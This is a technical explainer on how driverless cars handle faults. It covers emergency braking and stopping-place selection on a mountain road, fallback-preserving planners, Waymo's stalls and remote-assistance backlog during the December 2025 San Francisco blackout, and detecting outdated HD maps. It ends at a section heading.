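Working steering helps only for a short time. To follow the bend, which has a 60-metre radius, the tyres have to provide a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s² at 40 km/h and more than 6 m/s² at 70 km/h. On a wet road where the tyres can provide only 4 m/s², the car slides off the bend at about 56 km/h, and gravity accelerates it to that speed in five seconds.

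The ADS should first try any separate means of slowing down, such as the electric parking brake. If that fails, it can steer for an uphill side road or a bed of loose gravel, or scrape the car along the rock before it gains more speed. Scraping the rock at 40 km/h will damage the car and may injure people, but going over the edge at 70 km/h would probably kill them.

Research on emergency manoeuvres considers this kind of deliberate damage. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) rates each option by how difficult it is, how likely a loss is without it, and how likely it is to make the outcome less severe. In simulations of a T-junction, steering round a hazard was feasible with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds left before impact, and a controlled slide was feasible with about 0.3 to 1 second left. With less time, the only option might be to slide into a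 glancing collision instead of a head-on one. A runaway car on a mountain starts with more time, but its options get worse as that time passes.

### Hard braking when traffic is close behind

On a straight road there is little reason to brake hard, and the main concern is the vehicle behind. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied remotely driven cars that brake to a halt when they lose their radio link. Drivers behind cannot see the cause, so they have no reason to expect the stop. The same is true when a robotaxi stops because of an internal fault.

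The researchers extracted about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of vehicles following one another on a straight city street. In each simulation, the front vehicle braked at either 3.41 or 1.71 m/s². The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and could brake at up to 3.41 m/s². The ranges below cover two models of how that driver brakes.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions at 1.71 m/s² |
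|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are shares of simulated scenes, and the real crash rate could be far lower. Many scenes come from consecutive frames showing the same two vehicles, and the simulation does not estimate how often a car loses its link with a vehicle close behind. The results also depend on the limit set on the following driver's braking. When both vehicles braked at 6.5 m/s² and the driver took one second to react, the collision rate was about 10%. Still, braking more gently clearly gave the driver behind a better chance of avoiding a collision.

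A planner can combine this with the cliff calculation by using the gentlest braking that still stops the car in the space available:

braking = speed² ÷ (2 × clear distance ahead).

Stopping from 40 km/h within 60 metres of clear lane requires a deceleration of about 1 m/s². On the bend without steering, the car has only 10 metres before it leaves its lane, so it again needs 6.3 m/s². A lorry close behind makes such a stop more dangerous, but a collision from behind is usually easier to survive than a fall.

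A fixed braking rate does not allow for any of this. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. On that view, stopping in a straight line at a preset rate is a last resort for a car that has lost its sensors.

### Comparing the places to stop

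Suppose the car's main electrical supply has failed but the steering and brakes still work. The ADS can stop where it is, on a blind bend, or continue for 100 metres to a short straight or 500 metres to a lay-by. To choose between them, it has to weigh four things.

The chance of reaching each stopping place depends on the energy left, the state of the steering and brakes, and the number of bends on the way. If the motor has failed, a car that brakes to a halt can move again only by rolling downhill.

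The risk of being hit from behind depends largely on how far away an approaching driver can see the stopped car. A lorry at 50 km/h whose driver reacts in two seconds and brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop. If the bend hides the car until the lorry is 35 metres away, the lorry hits it at about 43 km/h. The risk grows the longer the car waits, because each passing vehicle could hit it.

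Passengers also need room to get out. A car parked tight against the rock may trap whoever is sitting on that side, while the doors on the other side open into traffic. A planner that always prefers the smallest gap to the wall will make this mistake. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may have no safe way out except in the lay-by.

Finally, the car may block other people. Even against one edge of a 3.5-metre lane, it leaves only 1.6 metres, so an ambulance would have to pass on the wrong side of a blind bend. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.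 In 2026, a car reportedly stopped in the way of an ambulance crew responding to a fatal shooting in Austin. The collection draws on news reports, hearings and a court case, so it cannot show how often this happens.

A simple score illustrates how the first two considerations interact. The probabilities below are invented, and the score weights a crash on the way, which could end in a fall, five times as heavily as a collision from behind.

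| Stopping place | Chance of crashing on the way | Chance of a collision from behind while waiting | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind bend, now | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Short straight, 100 m | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5 |
| Lay-by, 500 m | 3% | 0.2% | 15.2 |

The short straight is the best choice, although it is neither the nearest place to stop nor the safest place to wait. If both kinds of crash counted equally, the lay-by (3.2) would be almost as good as the straight (2.5). The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about harm as well as on engineering data. A real planner would add terms for trapped passengers and blocked ambulances, and somebody has to choose the weights before the emergency and be able to defend them.

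Real probabilities are hard to find. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stopping in the lane with stopping on the shoulder, on motorways and on other roads, but their risk levels are only illustrative. They consider a stop on an urban or rural road less critical than one on a motorway because the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. That reasoning suits a city street but applies poorly to a blind mountain bend, so a planner should use the actual sight distance and traffic speed instead of the road type.

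Kröger and Brettin discuss how a remote operator might leave the car where it first stopped, move it slowly to a better place or return it to traffic. Moving a damaged car could make it swerve into a worse position, and it may confuse drivers who expect the car to stay put. But a stop that was acceptable at first can become unacceptable as conditions change.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. It hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Tandon and colleagues blame the sudden stop, but the dragging happened when the car moved again. After any impact, a planner should rule out driving on until the car or a person has checked underneath it.

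### Planners that always keep a stop available

An ADS that starts planning a stop only after a fault may have no safe way left to stop. In much recent research, the planner must therefore have a safe stop ready at every moment of normal driving.

Zheng and colleagues express the requirement as two conditions on the car's state x (its position, speed and direction) at each time step k. For some finite step K,

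x(k) is in S for every k up to K, and x(k) is in M for every k from K onwards.

S is the set of safe states, and M is the set of stopped states that count as a minimal risk condition. The car has to reach a state in M within a limited time without leaving S on the way. A steering failure may leave S unchanged, since the edge of the road is still in the same place, but it changes which states the car can reach. At 40 km/h on the cliff bend, the car may be safely in its lane when the steering fails and still be unable to reach M safely in time.

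*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes one way to preserve a route when a car approaches a place where parked vehicles or buildings hide other road users. The planner may carry out an efficient plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next time step, whatever the other road users do. If no efficient plan meets this condition, the car follows the fallback it stored one step earlier. A car that starts safe will stay safe, provided the calculation never underestimates where others could go. In practice, the researchers assume that others obey traffic rules, so the guarantee could fail if a motorcyclist cuts the bend on the wrong side.

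*Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) instead requires each plan to end in a state from which full braking will avoid a collision. The car can still be moving at that point, which avoids the very slow driving that would result if every short plan had to end in a complete stop. In a simulated motorway test, the planner overtook a slower car when there was room and stayed behind it when another vehicle was approaching in the next lane.

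Both methods could protect a car on the cliff road, but only if the check covers a damaged car as well as an undamaged one. At some speeds, a car under full braking stays on the road if its steering works but goes over the edge if it doesn't. If the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² on the slope, it can lose all steering at the start of the bend and still keep its front corner in the lane at speeds up to about 31 km/h. For a car with two independent steering channels, that limit is sensible once one channel has failed, but applying it to every bend on every trip would be excessive while both work.

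The planner can also fail by running out of time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) provides three alternatives for this case: the latest safe path from the unfinished calculation, a still-valid part of the previous solution, or a separately calculated stopping path. The previous solution is quick to use but may send the car towards a space that has since filled up. A new stopping path can account for the change if the computer has time to calculate it.

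These guarantees come from mathematical models and tests, mostly in simulation. Zheng and colleagues note that few designers connect them to regulators' definitions of a minimal risk condition or examine how perception errors affect the emergency stop. If the car mistakes a shadow at the cliff edge for tarmac, for example, a mathematically valid path to a lay-by can still be unsafe.

### Stopping places worked out in advance

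On a mountain road, the ADS should not have to search for a lay-by while its battery is running down. The operator can survey the route beforehand and store each possible stopping place with its length, width, slope, surface and visibility to traffic behind. During the trip, the car keeps a short list of the places it can still reach, and the backup computer needs its own copy.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) tests a related idea for unfamiliar situations with a system called FORTRESS. It uses large models that process images and language to identify possible fallback locations and the kinds of places to avoid. Because those models are slow, the system runs them occasionally during normal operation and stores the results. When a monitor triggers the fallback, a faster planner uses the stored results immediately. The researchers tested plans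 for landing on buildings in simulation and on a real drone, and FORTRESS found safe routes more often than the two methods they compared it with. Landing a drone on a roof differs greatly from parking a failing car, but using slow models in advance and a fast planner in the emergency would suit a car whose computing power may suddenly drop.

A stored stopping place may be unusable when the car needs it, because another car has parked in the lay-by, a rockfall has covered it, or the highway authority has turned the shoulder into a traffic lane. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), a study of a vehicle that protects roadworks, assumes that an obstacle will appear on the hard shoulder about once a week. The car therefore has to check the space with its sensors before committing to it.

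*Clothoid Curve-based Emergency-Stopping Path Planning with Adaptive Potential Field for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) requires the final stopping point to be outside the predicted movement of other road users and any restricted area, and the path to it to be long enough for the car to brake. The driverless shuttle in *WATonoBus* (2023) scans up to 20 metres ahead for parked vehicles, pedestrians and bollards before choosing where to pull over at a bus stop.

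Twenty metres is enough to stop only at low speed. If the car needs one second to decide and then brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop within 20 metres from about 26 km/h. A car that approaches a hidden lay-by at 40 km/h will have to brake much harder or drive past if the space is full. The planner should set the approach speed by the distance from which the sensors can see the lay-by.

The car also needs a second place to stop. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes underground search-and-rescue drones that store safe landing spots as they fly and check the chosen one again before landing. If it is no longer safe, they delete it and fly to the next nearest. A car on a narrow descent cannot easily turn back, so its alternative has to be further along the road and within the same energy reserve. If each lay-by were unusable 5% of the time, having a second one within reach would cut the chance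 of finding nowhere to stop from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. This assumes that blockages at the two lay-bys are independent, which would not hold if one storm brought rocks down on both.

If both are unusable, the car should stop in the lane at the most visible point it can still reach, so it needs to keep enough energy for that stop while it searches. The planner should also avoid passing a good straight just because the map shows a slightly better lay-by round the next bend.

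An operator can find the worst stretches before any car carries passengers. If lay-bys are two kilometres apart and the reserve lasts 500 metres, a car that fails at a random point has a three in four chance of being too far from the next lay-by. A reserve of 133 Wh, the figure calculated earlier for a two-kilometre drive, would cover the whole gap. Where no reserve is large enough and a stop in the lane is too dangerous, Kröger and Brettin suggest removing the road from the operational design domain, even if the ADS can drive it well when nothing is wrong.

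## Driving on when the city loses power

In a blackout, a driverless car's batteries, brakes and computers still work. The roads are still open and match the map, but the traffic signals are dark. A car that can cope with dark signals does not need to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. But during the San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped nearly 1,600 times for two minutes or longer, sometimes in the middle of junctions.

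### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power failed after a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local utility. At its peak, the outage affected about 130,000 customers, according to CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions*. Waymo says nearly a third of the city lost power.

Waymo published its first account three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) gave more detail in answer to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses robotaxi services. SFMTA gave the city's account, also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines these accounts.

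| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities lose power and it starts recalling some cars; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for remote confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stationary Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
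| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and a Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |
| Sunday | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

In its statement, Waymo linked the suspension to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had called Waymo's co-chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Both the advice and the call may have contributed to the suspension.

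Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops under the CPUC's definition, which covers stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, 62 of them according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and 63 according to SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority. Both sources also mention about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 drove in the affected area that day, so that figure must be a count of stops.

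Waymo points out that not all of the stops happened at dark signals, and that some cars were stuck in traffic. But the count treats a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo's representatives would not say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFMTA believes its staff were too busy to record many incidents.

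Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when its remote staff began to fall behind. But the crew at the substation had to move a Waymo out of the way more than two hours earlier, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., so that backlog cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why the cars asked for confirmation

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Everyone stops at the line and crosses in order of arrival. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals this way on the Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to proceed, and waited there for an answer.

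The check is useful because a signal can look dark when a lorry, low sun or a dirty lens hides a red light. Drivers on the other road then have a green light and will not stop, so a car that applies the four-way rule could pull out in front of them. A person looking at the camera images may spot the mistake in a few seconds.

The rule does not settle what a car should do in a real blackout when police officers direct traffic by hand, as they do at some junctions, or when pedestrians cross in a continuous stream, as they may. One passenger, an engineer who works in AI, told Transport Topics (2025) that people were crossing all around his car and that he believed it "just didn't know what to do". He was guessing, but a car that waits until nobody is crossing could be stuck for minutes at a busy junction.

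The filing does not explain why requests surged at 5 p.m., even though signals had been dark for hours. The sun set just before five that day, and without street lamps the junctions may have become harder for the cars to make out. Growing congestion is another possible cause.

### Twenty requests a minute

Suppose that the fleet sends 20 requests a minute and that a remote assistant needs 30 seconds to answer each one. (These numbers are invented.) Each minute then brings

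20 requests × 0.5 minutes = 10 minutes of work,

which keeps 10 people busy without a pause. Nine people can answer only 18 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait nearly seven minutes. As long as requests keep coming at that rate, the backlog grows without limit. In a real fleet the rate would eventually fall, but only because so many cars were stuck that few were reaching new junctions.

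Ten people are not enough either. Requests arrive in bunches, and time that staff lose during a lull does not help them in the next rush. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and answers of varying length, gives these waits:

| Remote assistants | Average wait for an answer to begin |
|---|---|
| 9 | Nearly 7 minutes after an hour, and rising |
| 10 | Rises slowly and never settles |
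| 11 | About 20 seconds |
| 12 | About 7 seconds |

If each answer takes 30 seconds, 20 requests a minute need 10 people, so an operator with 12 on duty can keep up. But if crowded junctions are harder to judge and each answer takes 40 seconds, the same requests need more than 13 people, and the backlog starts to grow. Slow answers also cause more requests, because a stationary car blocks the lane, drivers swerve round it, and other robotaxis meet a scene they can't interpret.

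This calculation can't be repeated for the real blackout because Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the number of staff on duty. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. If all 70 had been on duty and each answer had taken 30 seconds, they could have answered one request for each of the 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes. So probably far fewer operators were available, or answers took much longer, or many requests had nothing to do with dark signals.

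Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that Waymo had conceded it received more requests than its remote staff could handle, although Waymo itself said that answers took longer than usual. Tesla also noted that its own cars had completed all their rides that day. Tesla competes with Waymo, and its cars had human drivers who could cross a dark junction without asking remote staff.

### A safeguard that works for one car

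A fleet of 600 cars, each requesting help about once every four hours on an ordinary day, would make 2.5 requests a minute. Handling them would keep little more than one person busy, so five assistants would seem more than enough.

When the power fails, each car meets 20 dark junctions an hour and asks for confirmation at one in ten. The fleet then sends 20 requests a minute, eight times the normal load and far more than five people can answer. A trial with a single car and an attentive assistant would probably have gone very well, because each car crosses nine out of ten dark junctions unaided and makes only two requests an hour.

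This is a common-cause failure, like one that disables both of a car's power supplies. The staffing plan relies on cars needing help at different times, but a blackout causes them to need it at once. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because the software determined how often the cars requested help and how long they waited.

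Stationary cars also block each other. Stanford CIS, commenting on pictures of this, noted that somebody may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. That is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Remote staff should first answer any car in the path of an ambulance, then the car at the front of such a group. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system.

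An operator can also reduce the work by having assistants check each junction for the whole fleet instead of for each car. Suppose the blackout covers 200 junctions with signals, and an assistant looks at each one every 20 minutes and marks it as dark for every car. That is 10 checks a minute. At 30 seconds a check, the work takes five people, whether the fleet has 600 cars or 6,000. Assistants can only confirm that a signal is off, so each car still has to judge whether there is a safe gap in the traffic, which changes from second to second.

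### When a car may cross without asking

Before a car crosses on its own, it needs to establish that the signal is off for everyone and that the gap in traffic is big enough. It can check the signal by looking at the lamps facing other directions and at whether the cross traffic is stopping.

Suppose the car has to travel 25 metres to clear the junction and accelerates from rest at 1.5 m/s². The crossing takes

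√(2 × 25 ÷ 1.5) = 5.8 seconds.

In that time, another vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 80 metres. The car therefore needs to see at least 80 metres along the crossing road in each direction, or have good evidence that approaching drivers are stopping. If a parked van blocks the view, the car can creep forward, turn right instead of crossing, or take another route.

Letting cars decide more often will shorten the queue, but some of those decisions may be wrong. The right balance depends on the current waiting time. A five-second check causes almost no delay, but a seven-minute one could hold up an ambulance. The operator's computers track the length of the queue, so they can send this figure to the cars and, when it is long, have them request checks only at the most doubtful junctions.

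The car should also send its request earlier, because a car that waits for a reply at the stop line blocks the lane. If it asks 200 metres before the junction while driving at 30 km/h, the remote staff have 24 seconds to reply before it arrives. If no answer comes, the car can still pull in at the kerb or turn off.

### Recognising a regional outage

A single dark traffic signal may have a blown fuse or a hidden lamp, but ten in the same district almost certainly mean a power cut. The car can then assign a much higher probability to the next signal being off too. It can gather some evidence of a power cut by itself, from several dark junctions in a row, unlit street lamps and dark shop windows. Sharing observations across the fleet is better because a dirty lens on one car could produce the same pattern.

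Waymo says that it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. The alert should help, but on 20 December it would presumably have sounded at about 5 p.m., less than an hour before Waymo suspended the service, even though Waymo had detected the first dark signals at around noon. An alert based on the dark signals that cars detect, rather than on their requests for help, could have given Waymo several hours' warning.

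The marked region must not override what the car sees at each junction. Power often returns one district at a time, and a car that keeps treating working signals as dark could drive through a red light. The marking should also expire after a short time unless a new observation confirms it.

### When the data network fails as well

Phone masts need electricity too. Many have backup batteries, but these may last only a few hours, and heavy phone use can overload the masts that still work. TechCrunch's *Waymo suspends service in San Francisco as robotaxis stall during blackout* mentioned interruptions to mobile service as one possible cause of the December stops. Waymo attributes the stops to slow human responses and doesn't mention a network failure in its filing, so there is little evidence that lost connections played any part.

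In a longer blackout, network failures could become the main problem. A car that waits for remote staff to answer its request will wait forever if the request never reaches them. The car cannot always tell whether the network has failed or the staff are busy, so it needs a time limit that works in both cases. For example, after 20 seconds it could look again for a safe gap, then consider turning right, and then go to a stopping place that does not block the junction.

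The car must also have everything it needs for this on board, including the map and a list of legal places to park. If every car in the fleet has the same list, dozens may head for the same stretch of kerb, so the operator should assign them different places in advance. It should also give them a standing instruction for a long loss of contact, because it won't be able to recall them then. A sensible instruction would be to finish the current trip if the route is passable, then park and accept no more passengers.

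Under remote assistance, the ADS always does the driving, so losing the network should not by itself force a car to stop. After the blackout, Waymo apparently said that its cars could operate without a wireless signal. Briefly's *Supervisor Mahmood Calls For Hearings Into Waymo After This Weekend's Mass-Stalling Shambles* relays the claim from the local news site SFist and qualifies it with "allegedly". A car that can drive without a signal may still be unable to complete a confirmation check, so the important test is how a fleet behaves at dark junctions with its radios off.

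### When to take the fleet off the road

Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged and nearly five hours after the main outage began. The city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension. Some of them may describe cars that had already been stuck for a while, but recalling cars also creates new requests for help. If 600 cars each cross 10 dark junctions on the way home and ask for help at one in ten, they send 600 more requests. Twelve people working only on these requests would need 25 minutes to answer them, and longer if they already had a backlog.

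An operator should therefore start withdrawing its cars while it still has spare capacity. If its 12 staff can answer 24 requests a minute, it might stop accepting trips when requests reach 15 a minute and begin parking cars at 19. Parking at a nearby kerb is usually better than a long drive to a depot, particularly if the depot has no power for charging. Waymo did something like this in December, when it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves.

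Withdrawing too readily could also strand people who rely on robotaxis, because a blackout may stop trams and trains. Waymo said, according to *Fortune*, that most active trips had finished before the cars parked or returned, so a service can close to new passengers without abandoning those already on board.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. during a storm, after cars had blocked flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later it paused at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A substation fire comes without a forecast, so an operator needs thresholds that it can apply within minutes. But storms can also cut power, so a storm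 warning can be a reason to withdraw cars early for both flooding and power cuts.

A call from the city is a poor trigger for a company's emergency response. One afternoon in June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent a total of 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text message. Waymo described the December outage as a "novel challenge", but the city had already had trouble getting help through the hotline in June.

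### What has changed since the blackout

Besides the alert, the regional marking and the triage system, Waymo says it has updated its software so that its cars cross dark junctions more decisively, revised its response to power outages and improved its staffing for major incidents. At the March hearing, its representatives could not say how many people it had added and would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. In December, the city had sent two such messages about the burning building, but a Waymo still blocked a fire crew on its way there.

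A smaller outage in July 2026 cut power to nearly 7,000 customers and affected traffic signals, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service for an hour, according to Byoviral's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026), which collects other outlets' reports. The pause suggests that Waymo now withdraws its cars more quickly. But the outage was a weak test of how the new software handles dark junctions, because it was about a twentieth the size of December's and the cars stopped taking passengers for much of it.

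*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, want operators to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said. SFMTA similarly asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and data on the number, length and location of stops. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026) complained that Waymo was still redacting much of this data from its public reports almost a year after the blackout.

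Waymo could show whether the software is better by publishing, for each outage, the number of confirmation requests per hundred dark junctions and the longest waits for an answer. In the example with 600 cars, reducing requests from one junction in ten to one in forty would cut the number of busy assistants from 10 to between two and three. But Waymo would also have to publish any collisions and near misses at those junctions, since riskier driving can easily shorten the queue of requests.

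## Noticing that the map is wrong and acting on it

The streets still matched the map during the San Francisco blackout, but they stop matching it when a city repaints a road or a crew closes a lane. The car must then notice that its sensor data conflicts with the map and choose which to follow. It may have only a few seconds to choose.

### What the map contains

An HD map consists mostly of labelled lines and shapes. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes the maps that driverless-car developers have released for research. Waymo's is among the richest. It includes lane boundaries, the type of paint that marks them, speed limits, crosswalks and speed bumps. It also links each stop sign to the lanes it controls, a link that may be impossible to determine from camera images at an awkwardly angled junction.

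Many maps also have a layer called a point cloud, which holds the positions of a very large number of points that a laser scanner has measured on kerbs, walls and other surfaces. The lines and shapes take up far less storage and are easier to plan with, but the point cloud gives the car more physical detail to compare with its own laser scans.

### How the car finds its place in the map

Satellite positioning is often wrong by a few metres, which is too coarse to place a car in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car therefore uses it only to fetch the right piece of map, then refines its position by comparing that piece with its surroundings.

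*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of this calculation. The car detects lane lines and other features, pairs each with its entry in the map, and searches for the position and heading that best align the pairs. It gives less weight to features it has measured less precisely.

Suppose that the car uses five features of equal weight, two lane lines and three stretches of kerb, and that the city has moved both lines half a metre to the left. The kerbs indicate no error and the lines indicate 0.5 metres each. The best fit is the average:

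(0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2 metres.

The car's estimate of its position is now off by 20 centimetres. That is a quarter of the 0.8 metres it had to spare on each side when driving the cliff road.

The result is worse if snow has buried the kerbs, because the car can match only the two lines to its map. Its estimated position is then wrong by the full half metre, even though every feature it can see lines up perfectly with the map. A good fit therefore does not prove that the map is right. Du and colleagues reduce the problem by first discarding features that appear to have changed and then calculating the position, but this works only if enough unchanged features remain in view.

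### How an outdated entry misleads the car

A driverless car might be heading east on a road that its map shows with two eastbound lanes and one westbound. If the city has since repainted the road with one wide lane in each direction, the new centre line runs through the middle of the old left-hand eastbound lane.

The error can begin in perception, the part of the ADS that interprets sensor data. If the software relies heavily on the map, it may dismiss a faint new line as a crack or tyre mark because the map has no line there. Lambert and Hays warn that a map used this way can produce "confident but incorrect assumptions".

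The ADS then uses the mapped lanes to predict where other vehicles will go. A westbound van in its new lane appears to have strayed over the centre line, so the software may predict that it will move back, although its driver has no reason to.

The planner then chooses a path. Lambert and Hays compare mapped lanes to rails that constrain where a car may travel. In this case, the car follows the old left-hand lane, which puts half the car's width in the van's path.

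Perception, prediction and planning all use the same outdated map, so their outputs may be consistent, and a check that only compares them would miss the error. The car needs a check that can reject the map, such as a planner rule against driving into space that an oncoming vehicle is about to occupy, whatever lanes the map shows.

### Cars that build the road model as they drive

A car could avoid the danger of an outdated map by driving without one. Neural networks can now turn camera images into a plan of the surrounding lanes several times a second. A car that uses this method detects the new centre line as soon as the paint is visible and has no old line stored that could conflict with it.

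A driverless car cannot see what is hidden. Suppose it is following a lorry at 50 km/h and their lane ends 80 metres ahead. A stored map gives the car nearly six seconds' notice. Without the map, the car may learn that the lane is ending only when the lorry moves over.

| | Car with an HD map | Car that builds its road model |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes hidden by traffic, snow or a bend | Takes them from the map | Has to guess or slow down |
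| Newly painted lanes | May follow the old layout | Follows what it sees |
| Worn or missing paint | Fills the gap from the map | May lose the lane |
| Stored data it still needs | Lane-level map and route | Route, and often a simple road map |

Designs with and without stored maps can overlap, because a car that starts without a map may come to depend on one. Du and colleagues propose that a car without a stored map should do only basic tasks, such as staying in its lane and braking for obstacles. Once several cars have driven the road, a server combines what they saw into a shared map, which later cars use to see further and reach Level 4.

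A car that detects lanes as it drives, instead of storing them in a map, can handle repainted lane markings, but it still needs navigation data to know which roads lead to its destination. If that data includes a bridge that no longer exists, the car will head for the bridge, as human drivers have done when following a wrong route on a screen.

### Comparing the map with the road

Change detection is the task of finding where the map no longer matches the road. In 2021, Lambert and Hays built the first public collection of real map changes for testing it, using recordings from a driverless fleet. The collection has 1,043 drives, averaging 54 seconds each, from six North American cities. More than 200 of the drives include a real change to lanes or crosswalks.

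Their most successful approach works from the view of the front camera:

1. The computer takes the car's position and fetches the map around it.
2. It draws the mapped lanes and crosswalks as they should look from the camera. Laser measurements show which of them are behind a vehicle or building, and it leaves those out.
3. It combines the drawing with the camera image, along with labels from another network that mark which pixels are road, lane paint or crosswalk.
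4. A neural network judges whether the drawing and the image match.
5. A further calculation finds the parts of the image that most influenced the answer, which gives a rough location for the change.

Real changes are too rare to provide much training data, so the researchers made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for example deleting a crosswalk or adding a bicycle lane, while leaving the camera images unchanged. The network averaged 84% accuracy on edited maps and 72% on real changes. It detected 67% of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 22% of the unchanged ones. Training it with some of its inputs randomly blanked out raised the detection rate to 72%, but also the false alarm rate to 26%.

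The drop from 84% to 72% suggests that any detector tested only on artificial changes may do worse on real ones. Real changes can be subtler than a deleted crosswalk, and road crews often leave traces of the old paint. Lambert and Hays consider their detectors far too inaccurate to use in a car.

The stage at which the network combined its inputs also made a large difference. A version that processed the camera image and the map separately and compared them only at the end caught 13% of the changes, no better overall than guessing. It had probably lost the fine detail needed to line up one strip of paint with another.

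Du and colleagues' software sorts individual lines and crosswalks into those that match the map, those that are outdated and those that are new, rather than judging whether a whole scene has changed. Each mapped item enters the network as a candidate, and the network gives it a confidence score based on what the sensors detect. A low score suggests that the item is no longer there. Judging each item separately is more useful to a planner, which can keep using the nearside kerb while ignoring the old centre line. The software also runs in the car, so the planner can respond before anyone has corrected the shared map. But a line hidden under a parked lorry may also get a low score, and the software must not treat it as removed.

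Point clouds have had less attention. *SceneEdited* (2025) pairs outdated point clouds with current images and laser scans so that researchers can test whether a program spots the change and how well it repairs the cloud. A detector that works from images may mark the changed area accurately enough to raise an alarm, but too roughly to redraw a kerb.

None of these methods is aimed mainly at temporary closures. Lambert and Hays deliberately left such closures out, although they are far more common in cities than permanent changes. They argued that a car's ordinary object detection should handle cones and barriers. A fleet could therefore have an excellent system for updating its map and still drive into roadworks.

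### How much to believe one alarm

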